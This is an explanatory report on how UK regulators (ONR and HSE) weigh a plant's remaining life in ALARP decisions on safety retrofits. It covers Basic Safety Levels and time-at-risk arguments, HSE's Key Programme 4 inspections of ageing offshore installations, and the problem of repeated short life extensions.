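### Whether the cost is grossly disproportionate

Like HSE, ONR ignores whether an operator can afford a measure. Otherwise an owner could weaken its duties by transferring an old plant to a subsidiary with no assets.

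ONR does accept that problems with prioritisation, or with having the means to do the work, can sometimes count towards the "time" or "trouble" that a measure involves. An operator with only one team qualified to work near the fuel might use this to explain why the fire-suppression system will take an extra year, but it would be a poor explanation for never installing the system.

The cost-benefit calculation cannot decide the case alone either. ONR regards gross disproportion as mainly a qualitative test, supported by the figures. It also says that operators should not use cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice unless their alternative is demonstrably as good or better. Read strictly, that would mean a short remaining life could rarely justify rejecting a retrofit, since retrofit proposals usually come from comparing an old plant with modern good practice.

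But in the same guide ONR accepts that bringing an older facility up to modern standards is sometimes not reasonably practicable, and points inspectors to Appendix 2. The two positions are compatible if the operator argues mainly from the engineering and from what determines the closing date. For the fuel building, comparing £80,000 with £150,000 would not be enough. The operator would also have to explain how a fire could start, what already stops one from spreading, and why the building cannot stay open past the fourth year.

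An operator that can refuse one measure must still consider cheaper ones. Suppose that wrapping the building's electrical cables in fireproof material would cost £30,000 and halve the risk. With four years left, the spending limit for this measure is £40,000, so the operator has to wrap the cables even if it can refuse the full system. ONR expects operators to look for partial measures, combinations of measures, and new technology as it becomes available. SFRP's *Examples of ALARA/ALARP in the UK nuclear sector* (2021), a set of slides from the French radiation protection society that draws on an ONR presentation, already lists the need to consider partial and multiple options and to discuss discarded ones.

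An operator could misuse partial measures by fitting them first so that the full retrofit seems too expensive. With ten years left, the full fire-suppression system costs £150,000, which is below its £200,000 limit. If the operator wraps the cables first, only half the risk remains, the limit for the full system falls to £100,000, and the operator can say that the system costs too much. ONR guards against this by expecting operators to start from the safest option and to choose the safest option or combination that is reasonably practicable. The operator therefore has to show that the full system is not reasonably practicable, judged against the risk before the cables are wrapped, before choosing the wrap alone.

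### Why a yearly risk limit still applies

The operator concludes that the law does not require the retrofit and that the plant can keep running without it. The operator may be right on the first point and still have to shut the plant down if the risk is above a Basic Safety Level.

For accidents at nuclear sites, ONR sets this level at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for people both on and off the site. HSE's general limit for workers is ten times higher, but ONR chose a stricter figure for accidents because most of the risk to people on British nuclear sites comes from normal operation.

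The number of years left does not affect a yearly limit. For example, suppose Plant A exposes a worker to a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year and closes in two years, while Plant B exposes a worker to a risk of 0.5 in 10,000 a year and runs for another 20. A worker who stays until closure faces a total risk of about 4 in 10,000 at Plant A and 10 in 10,000 at Plant B, but only Plant A exceeds the Basic Safety Level.

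A limit on total risk would be worse than a yearly limit, because it would let the yearly risk rise as the plant neared closure, when its equipment is likely to be in the worst condition. An operator allowed to expose a worker to a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year for 20 years could leave the allowance unused until the final year and then run at 20 in 10,000.

Most Basic Safety Levels are ONR policy, but two are legal limits on yearly radiation dose: 20 millisieverts for employees who work with radiation and 1 millisievert for people off the site. An operator who exceeds a legal limit must restore compliance, even if the plant will close soon. When a plant exceeds one of the other levels, inspectors following the 2014 principles should apply a very high disproportion factor and assume that further improvements are very likely to be reasonably practicable. The higher factor can outweigh a short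 remaining life. Inspectors should accept continued operation only if the operator shows that nothing reasonably practicable would reduce the risk in the short term, and they should ask for a plan to reduce it later.

In its 2025 guide, ONR expects the operator to stop work if ONR judges the risk intolerable, unless there is no safer alternative. The exception matters for plant whose hazard remains when work stops. For example, an operator that closes a building full of used fuel still has to cool and guard the fuel.

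Two other arguments for avoiding the limit are also weak. In the 2014 principles, ONR warns inspectors not to get drawn into arguments about refining a calculation until the answer falls just below a target, because a slightly different estimate does not make the plant safer. An operator also cannot rely on the argument that the country needs the plant's electricity until a replacement power station opens, because ONR says it has no authority to take "keeping the lights on" into account.

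### Time at risk

ONR treats a short remaining life as one kind of "time at risk" argument, in which an operator argues that a higher risk is acceptable because it will not last long. The 2014 principles describe two other kinds, one for a temporary increase in risk needed to keep a plant running, such as from disconnecting a safety system for maintenance, and one for an increase during decommissioning. Under Principle NT.2, which covers all three, there should be "sufficient control of radiological hazards at all times". The 2025 guide refers inspectors to NT.3 instead, but that principle is about uncertainty in risk estimates, so the reference looks like a mistake.

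The principle prevents operators from hiding a dangerous period in a yearly average. Suppose the risk of death from accidents at a plant is normally 2 in 100,000 a year, but rises to a rate of 60 in 100,000 a year for one month while a safety system is disconnected. The average over the year is about 7 in 100,000, which is below the Basic Safety Level of 10, but during that month workers face a risk six times that level. ONR says operators should avoid such periods except in special circumstances, which they must justify in advance.

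Averaging makes any risk look small if the period is short enough. An operator could use it to justify a missing safeguard one month at a time without ever having to justify its absence for the whole year. ONR therefore says that short duration should not be the sole argument, and that operators should take any reasonably practicable step to reduce the risk, however short the period. They should also have a way of regaining control if something goes wrong.

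The 2025 guide rejects arguments based solely on short duration, but it does so under temporary increases in risk, not under remaining life. The 2014 principles apply the guidance to all three kinds of argument, so the rejection also covers a plant near closure. The principles let an operator rely *predominantly* on a short remaining life if the end is irrevocably fixed, but the operator must still show that the plant is under adequate control until then.

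### Whether the ten-year figure has changed

The 2014 principles and the 2025 guide give the same number of years but use it differently. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), the consultation draft of the new principles, covers time at risk in principle RF.2, which gives no number of years.

| Document | Condition on the end date | Role of the ten years |
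|---|---|---|
| 2014 principles | The maximum future life is irrevocably fixed | The minimum to assume when the date is *not* fixed |
| 2025 ALARP guide | The end of life is irrevocably fixed | The typical maximum when the date *is* fixed |
| 2026 draft, principle RF.2 | A "definitive shutdown date" can support a broader case | None given in RF.2 |

The first two rules can operate together. An operator with a binding date four years away can base its case on four years, and one with no binding date has to use at least ten. But if the binding date were, say, 15 years away, the 2014 principles would allow the operator to use 15 years, whereas under the 2025 guide ONR would typically not accept a lifetime-based argument.

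ONR may not have meant to add an upper limit. An ALARP guide has accompanied the principles since at least 2006, when HSE still published them, and ONR says the 2025 revision shortened the guide without changing its meaning. Either an earlier edition already had the limit, or someone condensed a rule about a ten-year minimum into a phrase that reads like a maximum. An operator relying on a binding date more than ten years away would be wise to ask ONR which explanation is correct.

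The draft wording is less strict about how firmly the shutdown date must be set. "Definitive" sounds weaker than "irrevocably fixed", and RF.2 does not define it. But the draft allows the date to form only part of a broader, balanced justification, whereas the 2014 text let it be the predominant reason. ONR also adds a warning about operators who repeatedly extend a period of higher risk because they have not finished the work needed to bring the risk back to normal. That describes a late repair better than a plant whose owner keeps extending its life because it is still profitable, though an inspector could reasonably be cautious about both.

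The draft's general passage on Basic Safety Levels also leaves out the instruction to apply a very high disproportion factor above them. Inspectors would still have to focus on whether further improvements are reasonably practicable and consider closing the plant. If ONR adopts this wording, an operator above a Basic Safety Level will find it slightly easier to argue against an improvement because of its cost, but no easier to do so because the plant will close soon.

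### HSE's position and the courts

HSE regulates offshore installations and chemical works and is not bound by ONR's appendix. HSE's archived guidelines, written for its inspectors generally, list projected lifetime as one reason an existing plant may keep a lower standard than a new one. An offshore operator can cite ONR's conditions as an example of how another regulator applies the same Act, but it cannot insist that HSE use them.

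Onshore operators can weigh cost against benefit, as offshore operators can, and the years a plant has left affect the benefit in both cases. The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations, which cover sites holding large quantities of dangerous substances, require operators to "take all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. In its now-withdrawn guidance on the regulations, HSE interpreted this phrase as equivalent to ALARP. Taken literally, the phrase would make a closing date irrelevant, because a measure can be necessary for a plant's last two years.

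No court ruling on remaining life has become a standard reference the way *Edwards* has for gross disproportion. The cases named in ONR's ALARP guide deal with other matters, such as which risks are reasonably foreseeable. For case law on "time" at older facilities, the guide refers inspectors to a separate ONR document.

An operator could challenge ONR's ten-year minimum in court. The 1974 Act does not mention an irrevocably fixed closure date, and an operator with good evidence that its plant would close in four years could argue that four years was the right figure. ONR acknowledges that only the courts can finally decide what was reasonably practicable, though it expects them to find a regulator's view of good practice persuasive. The operator would have to produce its evidence, and board minutes discussing a possible extension would damage its case.

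ONR regards the ALARP duty as continuing and expects operators to reassess risks when circumstances change, so its acceptance of a short remaining life as a reason would not settle the matter permanently. If the operator later decided to keep the fuel building open for another six years, it would have to reconsider the £150,000 system with a new spending limit of £120,000 for those six years. The limit would be higher if the fuel stayed in the building after that.

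## Key Programme 4, HSE's inspection of ageing offshore installations

An operator that refuses a retrofit because its plant will soon close needs to know the plant's condition and how fast it is deteriorating. Otherwise it can't estimate how much harm the retrofit would prevent in the plant's remaining years. In Key Programme 4 (KP4), a series of inspections between 2011 and 2013, HSE examined how well offshore operators understood their ageing equipment. Inspectors found that operators maintained much of the equipment well but rarely tried to predict when it would fail. KP4 concentrated on deterioration, so it is much less help in deciding whether an old platform should get safeguards it never had.

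### Why HSE launched the programme

HSE's *KP3 Review* lists three programmes that came before KP4. Key Programme 1 (2000–01) dealt with oil and gas leaks. Key Programme 2, which began in 2003, dealt with accidents on decks and during drilling. Key Programme 3 (KP3) ran from 2004 to 2007 and dealt with asset integrity, the ability of equipment to do its job without endangering people or the environment.

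In KP3, inspectors checked the maintenance of safety-critical elements, the parts of an installation that prevent or limit a major accident, such as shutdown valves and fire pumps. They covered nearly 100 installations, about 40% of the UK total, according to *Ageing plant* (Berry, 2025), slides from HSE's gas and pipelines unit that date from before KP4 ended. The infrastructure was in poor condition on more than half of the installations. Operators struggled to assess the risk of postponed maintenance and to clear their backlogs, and many poorly understood the controls meant to prevent a major accident. SHP mentions backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance.

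HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3* explains that teams of three graded each topic by colour. Red meant non-compliance or a major failing, amber an isolated failure or an incomplete system, and green compliance. White meant that the team had not tested the topic or had no evidence. Offshore Technology reported that 58% of the installations were red or amber for the physical state of the plant and that 16% "of these" were red. Read literally, that means about 9% of installations were breaking the law because of their physical state, though the 16% may refer to all the installations. An industry representative denied that any were unsafe, arguing that HSE would have had a duty to shut down any that were.

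In July 2008, during a parliamentary debate marking 20 years since the Piper Alpha platform disaster, the government asked HSE to check what the industry had done since KP3. HSE reported a year later that operators had dealt satisfactorily with all the red grades. It still had concerns about asset integrity and warned the industry not to let the economic climate slow progress.

HSE launched Key Programme 4 (KP4) in July 2010. JOIFF's *Incident Report* (2012), a notice to industrial emergency services, describes it as HSE's response to ageing at a time of growing demand to run installations beyond their design life. SHP's *HSE’s offshore inspection programme to target ageing structures* (2010) reports that Steve Walker, HSE's head of offshore safety, told managers that 28,000 workers depended on offshore equipment being in good order "now and in the future". He wanted evidence that operators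 were treating ageing and life extension as a distinct part of their plans for asset integrity, rather than leaving them to routine maintenance.

HSE's best figures on how often ageing causes accidents came from onshore plant. About 60% of incidents that could have become major accidents involved technical integrity or control equipment, and ageing contributed to about half of those, or 30% of the total. The Jacobs report for ONR notes that two of the three incident databases behind these figures gave so little detail that researchers had to use considerable judgement to decide which incidents to count. The third, a European database, has better descriptions, and Berry attributes about 28% of its major leaks to ageing, which is close to the 30% figure. The researchers also found similar ageing problems in offshore leaks.

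### How the inspections worked

HSE first ran a pilot with three dutyholders. Inspectors used a standard set of questions for each of five topics: general management, structural integrity, fire and explosion, corrosion, and mechanical systems. They found that the dutyholders did not explicitly consider ageing when extending an installation's life. The dutyholders did not always give maintenance a high priority, commercial pressure influenced how they managed integrity, and they relied on contractors and outside inspectors.

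HSE also concluded that operators needed to know more about Offshore Information Sheet 4/2009, its guidance on managing ageing and on thorough reviews (the periodic reassessments of an installation's safety case that the law requires). HSE had issued the sheet only the year before KP4 began.

The full programme also covered electrical and control equipment, pipelines, and human and organisational factors, which have their own headings in HSE's *Offshore Installations*, its list of guidance from the KP4 period. Inspectors assessed 33 installations run by a range of operators, according to Energy Voice's *HSE reveal North Sea findings*. KP3's figures imply a UK total of about 250 installations, so KP4 covered roughly one in eight. Some inspections took place onshore, presumably in the offices where companies keep their records and plan maintenance.

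HSE published an interim report in November 2012 and a final report in 2014. It grouped the interim findings into strengths, good practices and areas that needed more attention. *Ageing and life extension of offshore installations*, HSE's summary of the programme, also describes strengths and areas for additional focus, and gives no equivalent of KP3's 58%. In KP3, HSE mainly graded the equipment's present condition and upkeep, whereas in KP4 it examined how operators were preparing for the equipment's future condition. We therefore can't tell whether the platforms had improved by comparing the two programmes.

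### Half of all fixed platforms were past their design life

Most accounts of KP4 mention that about half of all fixed platforms on the UK continental shelf had outlived their design life. The figure does not refer to the 33 installations that HSE inspected. SHP's *Offshore industry must do more on workforce involvement, says HSE*, an article on the interim report, gives the usual design life as 25 years, so a platform that began production before about 1987 had passed it by the time HSE published that report.

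SHP reported that half the fixed platforms had exceeded their original design life, while Energy Voice reported that half had reached or exceeded it. Cooper and Brooker, two lawyers writing in *Offshore*, said about half were approaching or past their "anticipated field life". This differs from design life because it depends on how long the operator expected the field to produce. For example, a platform in its twentieth year, with a design life of 25 years and a field expected to last 18, is past its anticipated field life but not its design life.

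These versions show only that, for about half of Britain's fixed platforms, the period covered by the original design calculations had ended or soon would. They don't give the share of platforms that were unsafe or close to shutting. For pipelines, Berry estimated that about a quarter had passed their design life and that the share might exceed half within ten years.

### Structures, pipelines and floating installations

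The structural engineers were doing some of what HSE wanted. They turned inspection data into short reports, analysed trends in the defects and reported the results to senior managers, as Maslin describes in *Protecting assets through better data trending*. But some companies' structural analyses were out of date, and some fatigue and redundancy analyses were incomplete or missing. A redundancy analysis shows whether a structure would stay up if one of its members broke.

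A missing fatigue analysis directly affects the remaining-life argument. Without the analysis, the operator of the hypothetical platform in the first section could not say that its legs would last until 2035.

On pipelines, companies had worked together to improve the inspection of flexible risers, the bendable pipes that carry fluids up from the seabed. They also had sophisticated computer models of corrosion, but HSE wanted them to validate the models at suitable intervals and predict corrosion further ahead. Long-term predictions need information from reservoir engineers, because a maturing field often produces more water or sulphides, which can worsen corrosion.

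Floating installations age differently from fixed ones, and a significant number were near or past their design life in 2012. Most ships regularly go into dry dock, where workers can inspect and repair the hull. NOPSEMA's *Ageing assets and life extension* (2026), guidance from the Australian offshore regulator, notes that a floating production vessel may stay on its field for years without dry-docking. Its operator therefore has to inspect and repair the hull at sea, or stop production and take the vessel off the field.

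### Fire protection, process plant and control equipment

Inspectors were most positive about fire and explosion systems. Operators had good planned maintenance routines, including some analysis of data trends. They had increased inspection of older installations and replaced equipment. Some had in-house integrity teams and named "system custodians" who looked after particular safety-critical elements.

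The interim report found that operators could identify most ageing problems in process plant through their ordinary operating and maintenance systems. HSE later wanted risk assessments to extend further ahead, covering near-, mid- and long-term risks. Pressures and fluids change as a field empties, and the oil or gas can turn sour, meaning it contains more hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and attacks some metals.

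Electrical and control equipment had the worst inspection results. HSE found a "widespread fix-on-fail approach", in which companies repaired equipment only after it broke. This approach is dangerous for a gas detector or an emergency shutdown system, though it can be sensible for a corridor light, because a fault in a safety system may stay hidden until the system is needed.

Fix-on-fail also works badly with obsolete equipment. The maker of the control system on our invented platform will stop supporting it in 2029. The operator can plan ahead by buying spare parts in 2028 or replacing the system during a planned shutdown. If it waits until the system fails in 2031, it may find that nobody sells the part or knows how to fit it. It would then have to stop production or run without the system, and a replacement designed in a hurry would probably cost more. HSE therefore recommended that the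 industry pay more attention to obsolescence.

### Forecasting failures before they happen

Operators often judged safety-critical equipment only as pass or fail. Tony Hetherington of HSE gave Maslin the example of an emergency shutdown valve designed to close in 8 seconds. In later tests it takes 12 seconds and then 18, but it still meets its acceptance criterion, so nobody acts.

Suppose the limit is 20 seconds and the operator tests the valve once a year. The closing time has risen by 4 seconds and then by 6, so the valve will probably fail its next test, and it may be too slow for months before then. Anyone who plotted the three results could predict this and arrange a repair. HSE described the habit of accepting slow decline as "normalization of deviance".

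Operators can also use corrosion trends to work out how long a structure will last while there is still time to extend its life. Hetherington suggested painting the structure more often to slow the loss of metal. If that halved the rate, the technical remaining life would double.

Most companies already had the data they needed. For *Data Trending to Support Ageing and Life Extension (ALE)*, Chambers and Harte (2015) were told by inspectors, engineers and contractors that companies did some trending to solve immediate maintenance problems but almost none to support decisions about life extension. The paper gives a snapshot based on discussions, not a count of companies, but Chambers and Harte worked for HSE and its laboratory, and their account matches what inspectors saw on fire systems, where trending was part of routine maintenance.

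Companies lost information that they had paid for. Their maintenance management systems often recorded only a pass, a fail or the repair time. For electrical equipment in explosive atmospheres, the entry was "OK" or "defect", which did not show whether an "OK" item was in good condition or nearly worn out. The contractors who measured the thickness of pipes and vessels usually kept the raw readings, and their reports did not necessarily give the exact location of each one.

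A wall thickness reading can be useless for forecasting if its location wasn't recorded. For example, a contractor might measure a pipe wall at 10.0 mm in 2010 and 9.6 mm in 2012. The wall is losing 0.2 mm a year if both readings come from the same spot, but if they come from different spots, the wall may have been uneven since the pipe was made.

Good measurements are not enough if nobody acts on them. Berry describes an onshore case in which very toxic gas leaked from a manifold, a branching section of pipe, that was less than 18 months old. The manifold wore out quickly, so the company replaced it about every 18 months, a schedule that assumed a steady rate of wear. But the plant had been starting and stopping unusually often, and liquid droplets had formed in the gas and eroded the metal faster than normal. Contractors' reports showed that parts of the wall had thinned to or below the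 minimum thickness. The company inspected the manifold more often, but no one decided to stop production.

An operator needs the same kind of information to argue that a retrofit isn't worth its cost. The answer depends heavily on how much the accident rate has already risen, and an operator that has never plotted its data does not know how much it has risen. KP4 therefore gives inspectors a good reason to ask for trend data before they accept that a retrofit would do little in a platform's last years.

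HSE also found that companies started some life-extension studies late, which can make an upgrade look less worthwhile. If the company in HSE's chemical-plant example decides to run its plant for ten more years, the spending limit is £37,100, and a £30,000 safeguard falls within it. If the company waits until five years into the extension to do the study, people on the site have already spent those years without the safeguard, and its price now exceeds the limit, which has dropped to £18,600.

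### Gradual changes, workers and lost knowledge

HSE criticised operators for having "insufficient plans in place to manage the consequences of creeping change". Creeping change is a series of small alterations, each acceptable alone, that together make a plant differ from the one described in its safety case. A platform might gain a pump one year and a temporary office the next, while its experienced technicians retire one by one.

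Cooper and Brooker, who had worked on the prosecution over the 2005 Buncefield explosion, saw strong similarities between that accident and the KP4 findings. A tank at the fuel depot overflowed because a level gauge kept sticking and a safety cut-off switch did not work. The underlying problem was that the site had not identified either device as safety-critical or tracked its performance. The site also tended to repair equipment only after it failed, and it had not managed creeping change. Buncefield shows that the weaknesses HSE found in KP4 can lead to a disaster, even though they sound like paperwork problems. It doesn't prove that the offshore installations were about to have a similar accident.

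According to the Jacobs report for ONR, HSE also found that some lists of safety-critical elements and some engineering drawings needed updating. Operators did not always consider ageing at the level of individual components, and they tended to base their audits on earlier audits instead of on future needs.

Large oil companies often sold older fields, along with their platforms, to smaller companies. Chambers and Harte heard that equipment and maintenance records sometimes went missing in these sales, though they call this evidence anecdotal. A buyer without records has to work out the platform's condition from scratch and is in a weak position to claim that a retrofit would prevent little harm.

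In the interim report, HSE found that all the dutyholders it had inspected were discussing asset integrity at a senior level and developing policies on ageing. It suggested building these policies into existing integrity programmes and appointing a manager to keep an overview. But it wanted dutyholders to involve their workers more. Some companies had held events for offshore staff about ageing and life extension. HSE called for "innovative approaches" to long-term involvement, which it was discussing with the industry body Step Change in Safety.

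Workers are often the first to notice a change, but they can also get used to it. According to an earlier HSE study of offshore cranes, summarised in the Jacobs report, operators of a worn crane may come to tolerate constant minor faults and miss a critical one among them. If a company lowers a crane's maximum load to extend its life, drivers who remember the old limit may exceed the new one.

### Maintaining old safeguards and adding new ones

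KP4 dealt mainly with keeping existing equipment fit for use. HSE wanted to raise awareness of ageing, examine how dutyholders managed it, enforce remedial work and develop a common approach across the industry. Cooper and Brooker list its recommendations, which concern obsolescence, performance indicators, audits and data analysis. Chambers and Harte likewise define ageing and life extension management as dealing with long-term degradation. An operator could follow all this advice and still have a platform that lacks a safeguard found on every new one.

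NOPSEMA's guidance includes a comparison with a vintage car. An enthusiast can keep the car in full working order long after the manufacturer expected anyone to drive it, but its brakes probably fall short of current standards. Meeting those standards would require an upgrade, because maintenance only keeps the original brakes working.

A closing date affects these two kinds of work differently:

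| Work on an old platform | Purpose | Effect of an early closing date |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing a shutdown valve that closes too slowly | Restores an existing safeguard | Very little, because people rely on the valve until they leave |
| Replacing an obsolete control system with an equivalent | Keeps an existing safeguard working | The operator may not need to do it if spare parts and skills will last until closure |
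| Changing the fire protection because the field now produces more gas | Adapts a safeguard to a new hazard | Lowers the spending limit, though the new hazard raises it |
| Building a blast wall | Adds a new safeguard | Lowers the spending limit |

An operator that lets a valve slow down because the platform will soon close is in effect relaxing an existing control, which HSE regarded as exceptional. When HSE summarised KP4, it made no exception for installations near closure and referred to managing ageing "through to cessation of production and into decommissioning". A planned closing date therefore mainly determines how long the equipment must stay in working order.

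The platform may have to last beyond the end of production, because people remain on board to seal the wells and take it apart. They need working cranes and fire pumps and a sound structure. Andrew Duncan, who worked on KP4 at HSE, told Offshore Engineer (2016) that companies increasingly accepted that they needed to consider decommissioning within their integrity programmes.

The fire-protection row in the table comes from another point in NOPSEMA's guidance. A system chosen for an oil platform may be inadequate once the field starts to produce more gas, even if the equipment is in perfect condition. A company that tracks only deterioration would miss this. Tracking changes in the fluids as well, as HSE advises, can show that a platform needs an upgrade.

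Obsolescence can also lead to an upgrade. An operator replacing a 30-year-old control system can rarely buy the same model and will usually get a modern one with more safety functions. If our invented platform closes in 2030 as declared, its operator can manage with a year's worth of spare parts after support ends. If it runs until 2034, it needs five years' worth, and a new system becomes the more realistic choice. Replacing the system makes the platform safer even if the operator's reasons have nothing to do with ALARP.

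KP4 therefore supplies much of the information needed for a decision on a retrofit, but not the criteria for making it. Inspectors could find out whether an operator knew its plant's condition, expected rate of decline and likely lifespan. To decide whether the platform also needed a blast wall, they still had to apply the tests of relevant good practice and gross disproportion.

### The industry's response and guidance

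Companies mostly welcomed the programme. Berry reported that most dutyholders were cooperating and that many had commissioned independent reviews of how they managed integrity. The trade association Oil & Gas UK argued that good management could keep platforms safe well beyond their original service lives. After the interim report, it also said the industry had already identified the weaknesses HSE described and was working on them. The final report's findings on forecasting and fix-on-fail suggest that the industry still had a good deal to do.

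Much of the response was guidance. OGUK's *Guidelines on the Management of Ageing and Life Extension* (2020), first issued in April 2012, came out of joint work with HSE that began in early 2011. It sets out a management system that runs from company policy through planning and performance measurement to audits. It also tells companies to plan for obsolescence, decommissioning, and the purchase and sale of installations, when records tended to get lost.

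The guidelines use the Forth Road Bridge in Scotland, which opened in 1964, as an example. The bridge showed signs of deterioration, but it also carried far more traffic than its designers had allowed for. Repairs would have dealt only with the deterioration. The example shows that the guidelines are meant to address changing demands as well as wear.

Oil & Gas UK published three more documents alongside HSE's final report, according to Offshore Engineer's *Life extension guidance issued*. Specialists from member companies wrote them with HSE inspectors. Guidance on floating production installations also dates from May 2014. The Energy Institute, a professional body, set up a working group to produce technical guidance and performance indicators for the KP4 topics, and later issued guidelines on the structures of ship-shaped production vessels.

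HSE treats guidance that an industry has agreed as a possible source of relevant good practice, so these documents have some weight in an ALARP decision. If an operator does not follow them, an inspector could reasonably ask how it achieves the same result. Because the documents are about managing ageing, they support demands for better monitoring and planning more readily than demands for new safeguards.

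### What inspectors have found since

Some later failings were more basic than poor forecasting. HSE served a notice on Marathon for failing to remove the insulation from pipework on its Brae Alpha platform to check for corrosion. Offshore Engineer's *The need for inspection* reports that no one had removed it for that purpose since the pipework entered service in 1983. Marathon's own 2014 strategy called for removal at least every 12 years. The company had also failed to act on a 2010 finding and missed an inspection planned for 2015. HSE concluded that workers had faced an unacceptable risk of serious injury from fire and explosion.

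*Revealing weak signals from offshore inspection* (2023), a set of slides from the Safety and Reliability Society (SaRS), gives a broader picture than the single case of Brae Alpha. It covers 147 letters that HSE sent to 56 dutyholders after offshore inspections. The letters contained 1,062 non-compliances across 18 inspection topics, about seven per letter. The main ones included breaches of the regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response. These figures include every kind of safety failing, so we can't tell how many were related to ageing.

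Inspections in Australia provide a partial check on whether the KP4 findings were peculiar to Britain. NOPSEMA, the Australian regulator, writes that its inspections over the past ten years have found the same problems on facilities from 4 to more than 50 years old. Both regulators say that age is not a reliable sign of an installation's condition, but NOPSEMA differs slightly from HSE in still considering it a useful rough guide to where ageing problems are more likely. That seems right, because age can help a regulator choose which platforms to visit, and inspectors can then assess their condition on site.

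HSE turned to company leadership after warning the industry in 2018 that its safety performance had stopped improving. The industry adopted principles for process safety leadership, and HSE inspected how 13 production operators were applying them. HSE Review's *Offshore industry engaging on an unprecedented level, says UK HSE* dates these inspections from January 2022 to May 2024. HSE's *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025) extends the period to October 2024, and SAFTENG's *Process Safety Leadership Assessment (UK’s HSE Energy Division)* explains that HSE made an additional inspection after the first 13 operators.

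HSE was encouraged by how far companies were engaging with it, though it also identified remaining risks. Leadership was one of the underlying problems in KP3, so the inspections dealt with something that had worried HSE for nearly 20 years. They looked at how managers ran safety and did not survey the condition of old platforms again. Good leadership also has to influence the people doing the work. HSE found repeated failures to isolate hazardous substances safely during maintenance, and The Chemical Engineer's *HSE highlights ‘inadequate’ offshore isolation practices* quotes one of its specialists as saying that the written procedures were fine but people were not following them.

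HSE still refers operators to technical guidance on ageing from around the time of KP4. Its information sheet on floating production units (HSE, 2025) lists the industry's 2012 and 2014 guidance and the Energy Institute's 2019 guidelines on ship-shaped vessels. HSE's current list of resources, *Offshore oil and gas*, still includes Offshore Information Sheet 4/2009. An offshore inspector in 2026 can therefore still cite this guidance when an operator neglects an ageing valve.

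## Whether repeated short extensions can avoid an upgrade indefinitely

An operator can keep an old plant running by extending its life a few years at a time. If the operator counts only the next few years of benefit each time it assesses a retrofit, it may never find the retrofit reasonably practicable, even though the plant ends up running long enough to justify it.

In its chemical-plant example, HSE assumed that the plant would run for 25 years, which gives a spending limit of about £93,000, so the company has to fit the £60,000 measure. Suppose the company instead announces that the plant will close in five years, then extends its life by five years four times. The plant still runs for 25 years, but the company now makes five decisions, each with a declared life of five years.

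| Decision | Limit for the declared five years | Years the plant will actually run | Limit for those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | £18,600 | 25 | £92,800 |
| Second | £18,600 | 20 | £74,300 |
| Third | £18,600 | 15 | £55,700 |
| Fourth | £18,600 | 10 | £37,100 |
| Fifth | £18,600 | 5 | £18,600 |

The company rejects the measure all five times because £60,000 is more than three times £18,600. With an accurate forecast, it would have had to fit the measure at the first decision, or at the second if it had not done so at the first.

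Suppose that at the third decision an inspector obtains plans showing that the plant will in fact run for another 15 years. The limit rises to £55,700, but the measure still costs £4,300 too much. It is justified only if the plant has about 16 years left, so an accurate forecast could have helped only in the first nine years. An early underestimate can therefore permanently rule out the upgrade, even if everyone is honest afterwards.

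The inspector could still rely on HSE's allowance for inputs that are uncertain by a factor of 3, since the cost is only 8% over the limit. But the company could reply that it had already used cautious figures. By the fifth decision the cost is 3.2 times the limit, which is more than the allowance covers.

Shorter extensions make the problem worse. A company that extends by one year at a time has a limit of £3,700 at each decision and could refuse almost anything that needs building work. ONR's ten-year minimum, which applies when nothing fixes the closing date, raises the limit to £37,100 each time, but the measure still fails at all five decisions unless the inspector assumes a longer life. The problem does not arise for safeguards that the company pays for by the year, such as patrols or hired equipment.

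A company that keeps refusing a measure may eventually have to fit it because the risk rises. If the chance of an explosion starts at 1 in 100,000 and grows by 7% a year, the limit for a five-year term is £21,400 at the first decision, £30,000 at the second, £42,000 at the third, £58,900 at the fourth and £82,600 at the fifth. At the fifth decision, the company has to fit the measure for the plant's last five years. By then, people have already been exposed to about 65% of the risk that it could have removed. This outcome also depends on the company updating its estimate of the risk, and the KP4 inspections give little reason for confidence that it would.

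Extensions also delay building a new plant, which is the safest option. In its withdrawn guidance on chemical sites, HSE said that it did not enforce improvements where the only concern was societal risk, the risk of an accident that harms many people at once. It asked operators to make cheap improvements voluntarily, and looked for larger ones when a plant reached the end of its useful life and the operator might replace it. Four extensions would delay that point by 20 years.

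### Why past years do not count

The company has a good defence, because each decision has to be based on future risk. In HSE's withdrawn circular on ALARP decisions, the legal comparison begins with "the risk that might be avoided", and a retrofit cannot avoid a risk that people have already run. By the third decision, ten of the 25 years have passed. An inspector who counted them would be asking the company to spend £60,000 on protection that justifies spending at most £55,700.

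A household that expects to move next year has no reason to insulate the loft. If it is still there ten years later and still expects to move next year, those ten years are a reason to doubt that it will, though the heating bills it has already paid are not a reason to insulate now.

The defence is right about the benefit, but it holds only if the five-year forecast is unbiased, meaning that plants with a declared life of five years run for five more years on average. For example, half might close after two years and half after eight. Some companies would then refuse measures they should have fitted, others would fit measures they turned out not to need, and the errors would roughly cancel across the group.

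The company can extend the five-year term but will not cut it short, so any chance of renewal raises the plant's average remaining life above five years. The company should have used that average in its calculation, but it used the five-year minimum, which underestimates how long the plant will run.

Regulators' guidance supports using a genuine forecast of remaining life. HSE wants to be sure that operators have not underestimated a measure's benefits "in any way", and expects conservative inputs, which for remaining life means a long estimate. The example behind the £93,000 figure uses the plant's "estimated lifetime", which need not match any date the company has announced. ONR asks for ALARP arguments to take account of "projected lifetime, including decommissioning", in guidance that covers both new and existing assets.

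ONR's ALARP guide comes closest to addressing repeated extensions. For projects that span many years, ONR expects operators to assess risk as a whole, not just for part of the overall period. The passage is about protecting future generations as well as the present one, so an inspector who applied it to a series of five-year terms would be stretching it somewhat. HSE's older warning against looking at risk in a "slice of time" also supports assessing the whole period.

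Periodic reviews alone do not solve the problem. DNSR (2021), the regulator for the military nuclear programme, expects operators to have arrangements for reviewing the safety case if they are considering running beyond the period the case originally justified, and expects a full review at least every ten years. An operator that mistook the interval between reviews for the plant's remaining life would calculate a limit of £37,100 at every review and reject the £60,000 measure each time. Similarly, the continuing duty to reconsider measures, described in HSE's circular, achieves little if the operator uses the same five-year figure each time.

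### Using expected life instead of the declared term

A better input is the plant's expected life, the average over all the ways its future might go. Suppose the company always completes a five-year term, and at the end of each term there is a probability p that it will renew for another five years. The expected life, E, is five years plus, with probability p, a fresh start with the same prospects:

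E = 5 + pE, so E = 5/(1 − p)

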